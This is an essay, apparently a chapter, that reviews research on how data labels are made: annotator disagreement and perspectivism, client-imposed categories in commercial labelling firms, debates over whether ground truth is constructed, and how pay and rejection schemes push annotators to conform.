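The meaning of a label can change while experts work. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams that included experts and found three ways of designing labels, which they call principled, iterative and improvisational. According to Högberg and colleagues, Muller's team found labels to be "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them", and concluded that ground truth looks less like objective truth than like the output of a social process. It can be both, since doctors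 who argue over a case may reach the correct diagnosis because they argued. But a senior doctor can also overrule a junior colleague's correct reading, and the finished dataset will contain only the final label.

Sometimes the people who know best aren't professionals. *The Consensus Trap*, a review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. A client who wants to know whether a leaflet is easy for these readers should ask them.

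### Do merged labels favour some groups?

Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, likewise count what people learn from their own lives as a kind of expertise, and argue that ordinary labelling leaves much of it out. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's backgrounds and experiences affect how they judge some items.
2. The people who label datasets don't represent the people whom the resulting systems affect.
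3. A majority vote keeps the most common judgement among an item's annotators and discards the others.
4. Merged labels therefore favour the groups that supply the most annotators.

Denton and colleagues support the first premise by citing a survey of people who had experienced online abuse, in which women were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. Munir and colleagues cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

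There is also good evidence that labelling pools are unrepresentative. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young. Many projects also set no limit on how much one person can label, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. The problem extends to chatbots. OpenAI used the judgements of 40 contractors to adjust its model GPT-3. Högberg and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers warned that these contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

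Merging labels can remove the range of judgements that a diverse pool of annotators provides. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the photographs in ImageNet, but a photograph entered the final dataset only if enough of its annotators agreed. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a finding that merged labels disproportionately match those of white annotators.

The conclusion follows only if the relevant experiences divide people along the same lines as the groups. Denton and colleagues say they don't always. In one example, having feminist and antiracist activists help label hate speech produced models that better matched the intended judgements. A client who balanced the panel only by sex and race could easily miss this experience, because activism isn't a demographic trait. Denton and colleagues also accept that a client may want annotators to set their own experience aside, for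 example when the labels should follow a platform's written policy.

Their paper gives no figures for how much a different panel would change a dataset, but it recommends that clients publish statistics on their annotators and, where possible, each annotator's labels. A team that included all five researchers followed it with *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which presents a framework for documenting how people labelled a dataset.

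### How well a group predicts a person

If background shapes judgement, a program given an annotator's background should predict that annotator's labels more accurately. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States.

Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer for each social group, such as women or people aged 18 to 24. Extra layers can change performance whatever they represent, so a third version kept the same layers but shuffled the annotators between groups at random. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 scores for gender, which count both labels equally and have a maximum of 100.

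| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The real groups gave no significant improvement over either alternative. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. A model can't gain much from group averages if the members vary widely.

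But the basic model had already learned from about 20 of each annotator's labels. The experiment therefore shows that group membership adds little once we know how a person labels. It may still help predict the labels of someone who has labelled nothing. The sample contained only 23 non-binary annotators, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The experiment also left out race. Fleisig and colleagues describe another study of hate speech in which race was an important predictor but gender and education were not. In that study, people's use of social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem also helped a great deal.

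Knowing an annotator's group can also do little to predict their individual label, even when the choice of group changes the merged labels a lot. Suppose 65% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group would call a comment toxic. Someone who doesn't know an annotator's group should always guess "toxic" and will be right 55% of the time. Knowing the group raises this only to 60%. But a majority vote of five people from the first group will label the comment toxic 76% of the time, compared with 41% for five people from the second. A client could reasonably conclude that demographic data barely help to predict individuals, hire everyone from one group to save money, and get a very different dataset.

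### Seven votes against three

Suppose "magpie" is a slur for a local minority in one town, and ten people label the comment "Another family of magpies has moved into our road" for toxicity. Seven have never heard the slur, so they read the comment as a remark about birds and mark it "not toxic". The other three come from the town and mark it "toxic". The majority label is therefore "not toxic".

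Counting each vote equally makes sense if the ten people have the same information and differ in their values. Here the seven don't know what the slur means. Most of them would probably withdraw their labels if somebody explained it, so those labels are errors. A statistical method that weights annotators by agreement could make things worse by rating the three townspeople as unreliable, just as Dawid and Skene's method misjudged Ann.

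Fleisig and colleagues trace this kind of mistake partly to two meanings of "bias". In statistics, an annotator is biased if their labels tend to differ from the true value, and clients often use the group's average as the true value. In ordinary speech, a biased person is prejudiced. The three townspeople are biased only in the statistical sense, and only because the client chose the wrong reference point.

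Suppose that, after hearing the explanation, four of the seven change their labels. The other three reply that the writer lives in the town, belongs to the minority and is joking about their own relatives. The vote is now seven to three for "toxic", and the remaining disagreement may be legitimate. The disagreement in the original vote came partly from ignorance and partly from a difference of opinion, and no way of counting the ten labels could have separated the two.

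If one annotator in 20 knows the slur, a random panel of ten will include nobody who knows it about 60% of the time, and all ten will then agree that the comment is harmless. The client would do better to send comments from that town to people who know the town. Denton and colleagues describe a similar project in Chicago, which needed people who knew the local language and gang activity to label images that young people had posted on Twitter.

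### Keeping the votes

A client who doesn't want to discard the minority's labels can train a program on the label distribution. For the magpie comment before the explanation, this is 30% toxic and 70% not toxic. A common training procedure penalises the program by

$$L(p) = -\left[q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $q$ is the share of annotators who chose "toxic" and $p$ is the probability of "toxic" that the program states. The penalty is smallest when $p = q$. With the majority label, $q$ is 0, and training pushes the program to be certain that the comment is harmless. With the label distribution, training pushes it towards 30%. Basile and colleagues mention an even simpler way to get this effect: put the comment into the training data ten times, three times as toxic and seven times as not toxic.

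Weak perspectivism collects several people's views and then merges them into one label, while strong perspectivism keeps all the labels for training and testing. Even a meeting of doctors who settle on one diagnosis counts as weak perspectivism, as long as all of them could say what they thought.

A label distribution shows how many people objected but not who they were. Three of ten annotators might label each of two comments toxic, in one case because the three townspeople always recognise the slur, and in the other because three unrelated people were in a strict mood. Giving the program one output per annotator, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' basic model, keeps this information. The program then predicts ten labels for a new comment, one for each annotator, and the client can see whether the same three people are likely to object. But each annotator has to label enough items for the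 program to learn their habits, and the method has no output for anyone who joins later.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the user choose whose predicted labels count. The model uses a comment's text and information about individual annotators to predict how each would label it. The user then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six townspeople and six outsiders, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who fit. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

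Munir and colleagues infer that truth is "functionally a product of who is invited to the table". But 86% of the classifications stayed the same, and a classification that changes with the jury may still have a correct answer that one jury missed. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so if the model has learned little about the townspeople, six simulated townspeople may vote like a stereotype. Orlikowski and colleagues add that Gordon and colleagues tested their full model against one that used only group information, so it remains unclear how much group information adds to information about individuals. The main advantage of jury learning is that the user has to choose the panel openly, whereas the panel in a majority vote is whoever happened to sign up for the work.

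### The case for perspectivism

A practical argument for keeping every label is that a client can merge ten labels into one at any time, but can't recover the ten from the merged label. Schlimmer's mushroom file, for example, combines species of unknown edibility with poisonous ones, and nobody can now separate them.

Keeping each annotator's labels separate can also improve the trained system. Basile and colleagues cite experiments in which models predicted better when trained on unmerged labels, including in medical imaging, where learning each expert's labels alongside the consensus improved accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues cite similar gains from modelling individual annotators on tasks that seem fairly objective, such as answering questions about a text. Separate labels also make decisions easier to challenge. If a platform removes a comment because its merged label is "toxic", the commenter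 can't find out whether every annotator objected or only a narrow majority of annotators from another country.

Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers, selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that the usual measures of agreement reward clients for removing dissenters, who often know something the other annotators don't. For instance, men's judgements of which streets are safe don't capture the risks that women face. Annotators from a region also often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might call the same depictions representative. The argument concerns accuracy as well as fairness, since the review cites a study in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid online workers.

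Munir and colleagues' selection of papers probably makes the case look stronger than it is. Two conferences on how people use computers, CHI and CSCW, supplied 187 of the 346 papers. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that published 16,453 papers in the period, supplied 18, partly because the team filtered its papers more strictly. Terms such as "epistemic justice" were enough for a paper to pass the first stage, although so were "label noise" and "Dawid-Skene". The review groups the papers by theme and doesn't combine their measurements, so it can't show how often a majority vote gives worse labels than the alternatives.

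It also goes too far in concluding that the correct label for subjective matters such as toxicity is "a distribution of lived realities". The seven people who saw only birds in the magpie comment didn't know the word's other meaning, so they weren't reporting a different lived reality.

### What perspectivism leaves undecided

Fleisig and colleagues support perspectivism but criticise several of its usual assumptions, including that demographic traits alone can explain disagreement. In one of their examples, Venezuelan workers seemed to mislabel images because some English category names covered a slightly different set of objects from their Spanish translations. Sorting these workers by age and sex would not have revealed the cause.

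If disagreement is valuable, clients also need another way to catch careless work. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree, and checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated. Such checks would catch somebody who clicks at random without penalising the three townspeople, but they would miss someone who consistently misunderstands the task.

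Somebody must also decide which disagreements are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limit is much harder to set for hate speech. If one annotator out of ten thinks an ethnic slur is harmless because the target deserves it, a perspectivist dataset can count that view as 10% of the ground truth, or the client can exclude it and say why. Fleisig and colleagues complain that researchers often avoid this choice, so in practice the result depends on who is on the panel.

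One proposal is to treat authority over labels as a range from democratic to expert-driven. At the expert end, only people with medical training should label a medical task, while at the democratic end, all members of a community should have a say in its rules. Recruiting more annotators from a minority can burden a small group with unpleasant work that doesn't benefit its members, and publishing detailed information about them can threaten their privacy.

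Even with a personalised system, the client has to decide which differences between users the system should adapt to. A chatbot could give each user the answer that people like them prefer. This is helpful when it explains physics to a ten-year-old, but harmful when it confirms a user's false belief about vaccines.

### Acting on one answer

Even when labels record disagreement, a system usually has to act on a single answer. A website, for example, must either show a comment or remove it. This requires a decision when the system acts, but it doesn't justify recording a single truth when the labels are collected. A court can reach a binding verdict and still publish a dissenting judge's opinion alongside it. Fleisig and colleagues quote the argument that free societies have always disagreed about important values and still found fair ways to cooperate.

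The decision can also take account of how much each mistake would hurt. Suppose $q$ is the share of readers who find a comment toxic, $h$ is the harm to each of them if it stays up, and $c$ is the cost to each of the others if it comes down. The site should remove the comment if

$$q\,h > (1-q)\,c$$

If 30% of readers find the comment toxic and the harm to each of them ($h$) is three times the loss to each of the others ($c$), the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7 (in units of $c$), so the site should remove it. A majority vote is equivalent to this rule only when $h$ and $c$ are equal. People will also disagree about the size of $h$ and $c$, and somebody at the company will have to choose them. But the company can then defend a stated choice about harm, instead of presenting the majority's view as a fact about the comment.

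A system often has more than two options. The site could first send the magpie comment to a moderator from the town. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if one annotator prefers a chatbot answer because it is concise and another prefers a different answer because it avoids discrimination, the chatbot can write a third answer that has both qualities. And if two radiologists call a lump malignant and a third calls it benign, their hospital can order a biopsy instead of taking a vote.

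## Who decides what a label means: clients, instructions and categories

Experts, townspeople and majorities can choose only from the answers on the form. If the options are "toxic" and "not toxic", even a perfectly chosen panel cannot answer "toxic to people from this town". In commercial labelling, the client usually writes the form and rarely meets the people who fill it in.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, traced labelling orders through two companies in the summer of 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, had about 200 data workers, and the other, in Sofia, had three employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Both are "impact sourcing" firms, which hire people from poor or vulnerable groups. The 24 interviews also included managers of larger labelling firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin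 company that orders labels for its own product.

### How an order travels

An order begins when a client turns its plans for a product into categories and instructions. A manager at the labelling company explains these to a project leader, who briefs the annotators. The finished labels go back up through reviewers and quality analysts, and the client accepts or rejects them.

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, took questions she couldn't answer to her team leader. If the leader couldn't answer them either, they went to the quality analysts and then to a contact person at the client's company. When the interviewer asked whether the client had the final say, Elisabeth said yes, and added that the client surely had its own hierarchy for discussing such things.

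People in the middle of the chain can alter a category without meaning to. In Sofia the founder, Eva, explained one client's instructions in English, and Ali, an annotator who also managed projects, translated them into Arabic for colleagues who knew little English. A translator has to find a word for "dent", and that word may cover more or fewer kinds of damage than the English one. But in the three projects that Miceli and colleagues describe, nobody below the client deliberately changed a category the client had set. When the researchers asked people at the labelling companies to define quality, most said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

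### Damaged cars

For the project that Ali translated, a client in Spain supplied photographs of damaged cars, a PDF with step-by-step instructions, and the software. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list (door, tyre, bonnet and so on), outlined the damage, and recorded its type and severity. Eva believed the client was developing an app for insurance companies, though she was vague about it. Ali checked the outlines every day but did not know what they were for. He had not asked, because the instructions normally contained everything he needed.

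Knowing what the labels are for matters most when the instructions don't cover a case. Suppose a photograph shows a fresh dent next to an old patch of rust. An annotator who knows the labels are for accident claims can work out that the rust probably shouldn't count, while one who doesn't can only guess or ask.

When annotators labelled similar damage differently, Ali called them into the office. Eva described these sessions as "alignment meetings". She thought most labelling problems came from differing interpretations, not laziness, and that the remedy was "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The meetings probably made the labels more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

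### Vehicles at a petrol station

In Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues watched a team that had to make up its own categories. A large local corporation had given the same trial task to several labelling companies and planned to hire the best. The task was to use camera footage to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started work together on the first hour of video. Some of them soon lost count, so the team leader suggested agreeing on categories first and giving each annotator one to count. They settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks while counting. They wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

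The team couldn't answer those questions from the footage. A company that wanted to predict fuel sales might sort vehicles by tank size, while a security firm would want police cars listed separately. The team worried because they didn't know what this client wanted. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst.

The contrast with the car project is therefore smaller than it looks. The annotators chose the categories, but they tried to pick the ones the client would have chosen. This was also a sales pitch, meant to please the client, so it doesn't show how the same people would sort vehicles on their own.

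### Faces

The third project, again in Sofia, was for a local company that wanted a face recognition system for mobile phones. Its instructions fitted into an email. Annotators had to draw a box around every face in a set of private-looking photographs and record three things about each person:

- **Sex:** male or female
- **Age:** 0–2, 2–16, 16–65, or 65 and over
- **Ethnicity:** Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican

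A two-year-old fits two of the list's age groups. The ethnicities mix nationalities with much broader groups, and there is no "cannot tell" option. There is also no obvious option for someone from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from there.

Yet the annotators found the work easy, and Ali said nobody had asked him any questions about it. When the interviewer asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The interviewer could hardly see any wrinkles. Eva said the company would ask the client when in doubt, and that "we usually obey everything that they say". Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected clients preferred a labelling company that didn't ask too many questions.

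### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues explain this acceptance with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to make one way of sorting the world pass for the way the world is. It depends on people accepting someone's right to set the categories while no longer noticing that anyone set them. A manager who says "for this job, count everyone over 65 as old" is using ordinary authority. An example of symbolic power would be annotators coming to think that the client's seven ethnicities are simply the ones that exist.

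Elisabeth described an earlier project in which she had been sure of her reading of the instructions until the client rejected the work. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along", rather than that the instructions could be read in two ways.

The rest of the evidence is more ambiguous. Annotators often said that the labels were self-evident, which Miceli and colleagues take as a sign that the client's categories had come to seem natural. But annotators would say the same if the categories were just easy to apply, as "car door" is. The theory may also be hard to test, because it can treat both an annotator's complaint about a category and the lack of one as evidence that the client imposed it.

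Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking annotators to describe some faces in their own words, then giving half of them one client's list of ethnicities and the other half a different list. If each half later called its own list obvious, symbolic power would be a good explanation. Miceli and colleagues did not run this test. They also chose companies with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be easier to see there, and they limit their results to image labelling at firms of this kind.

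### Grass and gravel

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found much the same one-way flow among people with very different backgrounds. They interviewed 25 annotators in India, all with degrees in engineering or technology, along with ten managers and twelve people who use labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled road scenes for self-driving cars, and employers had tested their programming skills before hiring them.

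Those skills gave the annotators little influence over the labels. Only one could remember a client adopting a suggestion, to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling software. The icon made the tool easier to use but didn't change the categories. Another annotator explained that they put objects fitting none of the client's classes into a class called "no class", and said this label met the client's criteria but wasn't necessarily right.

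One team had to label the grass beside roads. The client rejected the finished work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline did not mention. The two were hard to tell apart in some pictures. One annotator also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, because the car would keep at least 30 cm from any object it detected and so would never reach the grass behind a fence. People higher up the chain attributed this objection to laziness.

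He may have been wrong, because the client may have wanted a system that could recognise gravel anywhere, with or without a fence. A sentence explaining the purpose of the labels would have settled the matter, but the chain had no good way to deliver one. Only two of the twelve data users thought contact with annotators was unnecessary, yet the data users had no direct channel to the annotators. Wang and colleagues conducted their interviews by video during the pandemic and could not watch the work, so the gravel story rests on the annotator's account.

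Doctors who label data face these pressures too. Zajac and colleagues (2023), cited by Högberg and colleagues, found that regulations, commercial demands and differences in knowledge among the people involved shape the categories in medical datasets.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a checklist

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) focus on social categories such as race and gender. They argue that technologists in rich Western countries often write the instructions and, for legal and policy reasons, copy the categories from official forms. Workers in poorer countries then apply these categories to strangers from societies they may never have visited. The paper is theoretical and relies heavily on the two field studies, so it doesn't add independent evidence that annotators cannot object.

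The client decides a great deal just by wording the question. The client can ask "Does this statement offend you?" and leave the standard to each annotator, or hand out a checklist, with items such as insulting language or the name of a social group, and use the ticks to work out whether the statement is hateful. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments with dress codes and school meals showed how much a checklist and a direct judgement can differ. A checklist still relies on the annotators' judgement, since they have to decide what counts as insulting.

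Extra information on the screen can affect labels as much as the wording. Smart and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators tended to rate posts in Black American English as more toxic, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them that a post resembled that dialect. The annotators may have understood the posts better, or they may have wanted to avoid looking racist. Either way, the researchers, who were the client here, changed the labels by choosing what to show the annotators.

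### Does the client's control make the labels untrue?

The field studies suggest an argument against calling such labels ground truth:

1. The client fixes the categories.
2. Annotators cannot contest them.
3. The labels therefore record the client's view.
4. They are therefore not ground truth.

Miceli comes close to this when she writes in her dissertation that clients can impose their preferred "truth values" on data as long as they can pay workers to impose them. For the companies in these studies, there is good evidence for the first two steps, but the argument has problems starting with the third.

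A client who defines "severe damage" has a view about where severity begins, but it hires annotators to label photographs that nobody there has looked at or has a view about. Suppose that "severe" means at least two bent panels. (The Spanish client regarded its real definitions as a strategic advantage and would not let Miceli and colleagues publish them.) Under this definition, a photograph of a bent door and a bent wing shows severe damage. An annotator who marks the damage as minor has made a mistake, and the client would be making the same mistake if it did so.

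The fourth step fails because people can apply a stipulated category correctly or incorrectly. An airline may decide for commercial reasons, without consulting passengers, that a cabin bag can be at most 55 cm long. But that decision doesn't determine how long a particular bag is, and a passenger with a tape measure can prove the gate staff wrong.

A stipulation can make a label true only in the sense it defines. "Too big" on the airline's form means longer than 55 cm, so it would be silly to use the airline's records to study which bags are too big for people to carry. The face labels are easy to misuse in this way because words such as "old" and "Korean" already had meanings before the client put them on a list.

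The client was free to decide that "old" means 65 or over. But the annotators didn't have a woman's date of birth, so the label records how old she looked to somebody in Sofia. The client had even less freedom to define "Korean", because the woman in the photograph may know that her family is Japanese. Some of the labels are almost certainly false under the headings "age" and "ethnicity", though they might be fairly accurate records of first impressions under "apparent age" and "apparent ethnicity". The client's control therefore mainly threatens validity, because it lets one company attach a familiar word to a definition that nobody else has checked.

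### When the rule changes after the work

This defence of stipulated labels works only if the client has a rule and keeps to it. In its first guideline, the client with the roadside pictures asked for grass but didn't mention separating it from gravel, so the annotators' labels may well have been correct by that standard. The client then changed the standard and treated the difference as the annotators' mistake.

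If a client can do this to any item after seeing its label, a label is correct exactly when the client approves it. The labels then record only the client's view, and the argument against calling them ground truth succeeds.

A client can have two of its own employees independently label the same 100 pictures from the written guideline. This tests whether the client has a consistent rule or is only reacting to each picture. If the employees often disagree about gravel, the guideline isn't clear enough on gravel, and the client shouldn't reject an annotator's work over it.

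Labelling companies check their work against the client's requirements, so a mistaken category can pass every check. According to Wang and colleagues, the work usually has an accuracy of about 98% when it leaves the company, after up to three rounds of checking. This figure measures how closely the annotators followed the client's requirements. Smart and colleagues add that the gold labels used to train annotators and test models often come from the client or its own staff.

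### How a dataset can define the problem

Besides choosing the categories, somebody has to choose the question and the items. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, uses "ground-truthing" for all the practices by which people establish what will count as a correct output: defining a problem, selecting the data and labeling it.

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) draws on two years in a European computer science laboratory and describes its work on saliency, the quality that makes part of a picture catch the eye. Researchers who tried an early saliency program on ordinary photographs in 1998 could not score it properly, because "no objective reference is available for comparison" and viewers may disagree about what stands out.

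In 2007 Liu and colleagues solved this difficulty by changing the question. They stopped asking what catches the eye and asked which single object stands out. They then built a dataset to match:

1. They collected 130,099 images and kept 20,840 that, in their judgement, contained just one salient object.
2. Three people drew a rectangle around that object in each image. Liu and colleagues kept the images on which the rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels, which left about 13,000.
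3. For 5,000 of these, nine more people drew rectangles, and the average became the correct answer.

Only about a tenth of the original images remained after the first two steps. The annotators agreed in the third step partly because those steps had removed the pictures that people would have argued about. Liu and colleagues put the dataset online, and other laboratories began to compete on it.

Labelling objects with rectangles can give the less accurate program a better score. Suppose a starfish fills 60% of the rectangle around it. A program that traces the starfish perfectly finds only 60% of the pixels labelled salient, while one that marks the whole rectangle finds all of them and scores higher. Wang and Li pointed out this kind of problem in 2008 and relabelled 300 of the images with proper outlines.

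The three researchers Jaton followed wanted a program that could handle messier pictures, with several objects and faces of differing importance. No existing dataset had the right answers for such a program, so they made one. They gathered 800 images, 632 of them with human faces. One researcher suggested leaving out a photograph of basketball players because viewers might recognise them, and the program was not supposed to detect fame. Thirty paid online workers drew rectangles around whatever caught their attention. The researchers used the overlaps to calculate degrees of importance and then spent a week tracing outlines by hand, but a conference rejected the resulting paper.

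Jaton concludes that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". The history of saliency supports this well, since each dataset defined a different problem, whereas people usually describe an algorithm as the solution to a problem that already exists. But it doesn't follow that the people who build a dataset can make its answers true of the original question of what catches the eye. An eye tracker might show that viewers look at a face in the background before they look at the object in the rectangle. The label would then be wrong, even if all twelve people had drawn the same rectangle.

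People can also keep using a doubtful ground truth because they have no alternative. Högberg and colleagues cite an example from Jaton's *Groundwork for AI* (2023), a dataset for personalised cancer treatment. Its accuracy was somewhat contested, but researchers kept using it because it was the only one that worked for the task.

### Thermometers are constructed too

Jaton does not regard construction as a defect. He cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learning program without bias could do no better than look up the examples it had stored. "Bias" here means any outside guidance on how to generalize from the examples, and human labels supply some of it. Even researchers who train programs on unlabelled data usually need a labelled dataset to evaluate the results. Jaton is harsher in a short piece for Issues in Science and Technology, where he calls ground-truth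 datasets "limited and arbitrary" and concludes that the truths people extract from data are never totally objective.

Högberg and colleagues extend the claim to every ground truth, including instrument readings, because somebody has to choose the instrument and decide where to put it and when to read it. They call the process "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective", where "contingent" means that it could have been otherwise.

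The word "therefore" is a mistake. Thermometers depend on human choices as much as any dataset does. In 1742 Anders Celsius chose the freezing and boiling points of water for his scale and divided the distance between them into 100 degrees. He put 0 at the boiling point, and others later reversed the scale. But a child's temperature of 39 °C doesn't depend on who bought the thermometer or what the nurse was hoping for. A good thermometer from another manufacturer will show nearly the same figure, and one marked in Fahrenheit will show about 102.

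"Objective" can mean that no human choices went into a result. Högberg and colleagues are right that no measurement is objective in that sense. The word can also mean that, once people have made those choices, the result depends on what is measured, not on who measures it. Both a thermometer reading and a label can be objective in this second sense. For example, two careful people who share a definition of "van" and can pause the video should count the same number of vans at the petrol station.

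The comparison with thermometers doesn't justify every label. An alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer that agree at two temperatures can still differ by several degrees in between, because the liquids expand at different rates. Physicists had to find out which to trust, and they could check both against other instruments, such as gas thermometers, and against a theory of heat. The client with the seven ethnicities had no other instrument or theory it could use to find the errors in its list. Calling both the list and the thermometer "constructed" hides this difference.

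### Replies to the constructionists' critics

One objection that Högberg and colleagues answer is that the datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. This is true, but two different ground truths don't have to contradict each other. In one of their examples, researchers trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a new program was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which ground truth is "right" without knowing its use. But if the broad classes just combine the narrow ones, both can be right, as the same animal can be a spaniel and a dog. Which one is worth having depends on the use. A team choosing a landing site for a rover may need a distinction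 that the five classes leave out.

They respond convincingly to another objection, that more data would solve the problem. Annotators following the same email could label a million more faces and still have no obvious option for someone from Syria.

The last objection is that documenting every choice is too much work. Högberg and colleagues say that the work is necessary, and cite some public collections of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. When researchers tried a program on newly collected scans, its performance fell by 47%. This is a strong argument for documentation, but it doesn't depend on the idea that truth is subjective, since the new scans tested the program objectively.

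Undocumented choices can also limit a dataset without making any of its labels false. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were limited. The labels are still correct, but programs trained on the small images can't read the originals at full size. Högberg and colleagues call for "situated reliability", meaning that a dataset should be described as reliable for a particular setting and not in general, which seems right for MNIST.

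### Recording who decided

Miceli and colleagues want the documentation to record who held power as well as what procedure was followed. It should state whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning the categories reflect, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. Clients may resist, as the Spanish one did, because their categories are trade secrets. Miceli and colleagues reply that a record would also help the companies, because it would preserve knowledge that is otherwise lost when staff leave, and a labelling company could use it in a dispute with a client.

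*How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* response to Jaton, adds that people should examine how a ground truth is used from case to case, as well as how it was built. Högberg and colleagues also recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. For car damage, researchers could simply have annotators grade the same 500 cars by an insurer's definition of "severe" and then by a breakdown service's, and count how many cars change category.

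Miceli also wants the record to include workers' disagreements. In the roadside project, that record would have contained the original guideline, the date gravel became a separate category, and the annotator's remark about the fence. Anyone who later used the pictures could then tell which labels followed the old rule and decide whether the gravel distinction mattered.

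## How pay and job insecurity shape the answers

An annotator who thinks a client's gravel rule is pointless will usually follow it anyway, because the client can refuse to pay for the work. This needn't harm the labels if the client has written the rule down and everybody applies it. Labels suffer when annotators have an honest answer of their own but expect to lose money by giving it.

### When the honest answer pays less

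Suppose an annotator is sure that a comment is toxic but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the other annotators will label it "not toxic". The client pays 10 cents per label, and only for labels that match the majority. Answering "toxic" then earns an average of 3 cents, while answering "not toxic" earns 7. The annotator can more than double their average pay by giving a label they believe is false.

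Matching pay does little harm on easy items. An annotator who is 90% sure that the majority will agree earns 9 cents on average by being honest and 1 cent by lying. Only people who expect to be outvoted have a reason to lie, and some of them know something the others don't. The three townspeople who recognise "magpie" as a slur also know that most outsiders have never heard it, so they would earn more by marking the comment harmless. They lost the earlier vote seven to three, but their labels were still in the data. With matching pay the vote could easily be ten to nil, and their dissent would be missing from the data even if the client took the perspectivists' advice and kept every label.

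Paying annotators for matching each other's answers can produce a unanimous answer that none of them believes. If five annotators all find a comment toxic but each expects the others to call it harmless, all five will write "not toxic" and collect their 10 cents. The payment seems to confirm their mistaken belief about each other, so they will probably do the same next time.

### Speed, rejection and the next contract

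Paying per item, for example, creates similar pressure because it rewards speed. Suppose reading a comment carefully takes 20 seconds and the client accepts 95% of the resulting labels, while skimming takes 10 seconds and the client accepts 80%. At 10 cents per accepted label, the careful annotator earns $17.10 an hour and the skimmer earns $28.80. The client would have to reject more than half of the skimmer's labels before careful reading paid better.

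Clients reject work to discourage skimming, but the client who judges the work also saves money by rejecting it. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, describe "mass rejections" on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which clients reject legitimate work to get extra labour for free. Even an honest client will mostly reject labels it thinks are wrong, so an annotator who fears rejection has a reason to work out what the client expects.

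A time limit can turn an hourly wage into something close to payment per item. If the client pays for five minutes and the task needs ten, the annotator has to skip it, guess, or work five minutes for free. Hurried guesses are also likely to be wrong in the same direction. An annotator rushing to compare two long chatbot answers can quickly see which is better organised, but checking the facts takes longer. If every annotator judges by organisation instead, a majority vote won't remove the errors.

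These pressures are harder to resist when annotators aren't told what the labels are for, because they then learn what the client wants mainly from having their work rejected.

The biggest threat is removal from the project. Aroyo and Welty's filter, for example, dropped workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd. Let $m$ be the chance that the majority will disagree with the annotator's honest answer, $b$ the pay for a match, $r$ the extra risk of removal after a mismatch, and $L$ the income that the annotator would lose by being removed. The average gain from hiding the honest answer is

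$$(2m-1)(b + rL)$$

With $m$ at 0.7 and no risk of removal, the gain is 4 cents, as in the first example. An annotator who earns $435 a week and would need four weeks to find other work would lose $1,740 if removed. If each mismatch raises the chance of removal by one in a thousand, $rL$ is $1.74 and the gain from conforming is 74 cents, on a label that pays 10 cents.

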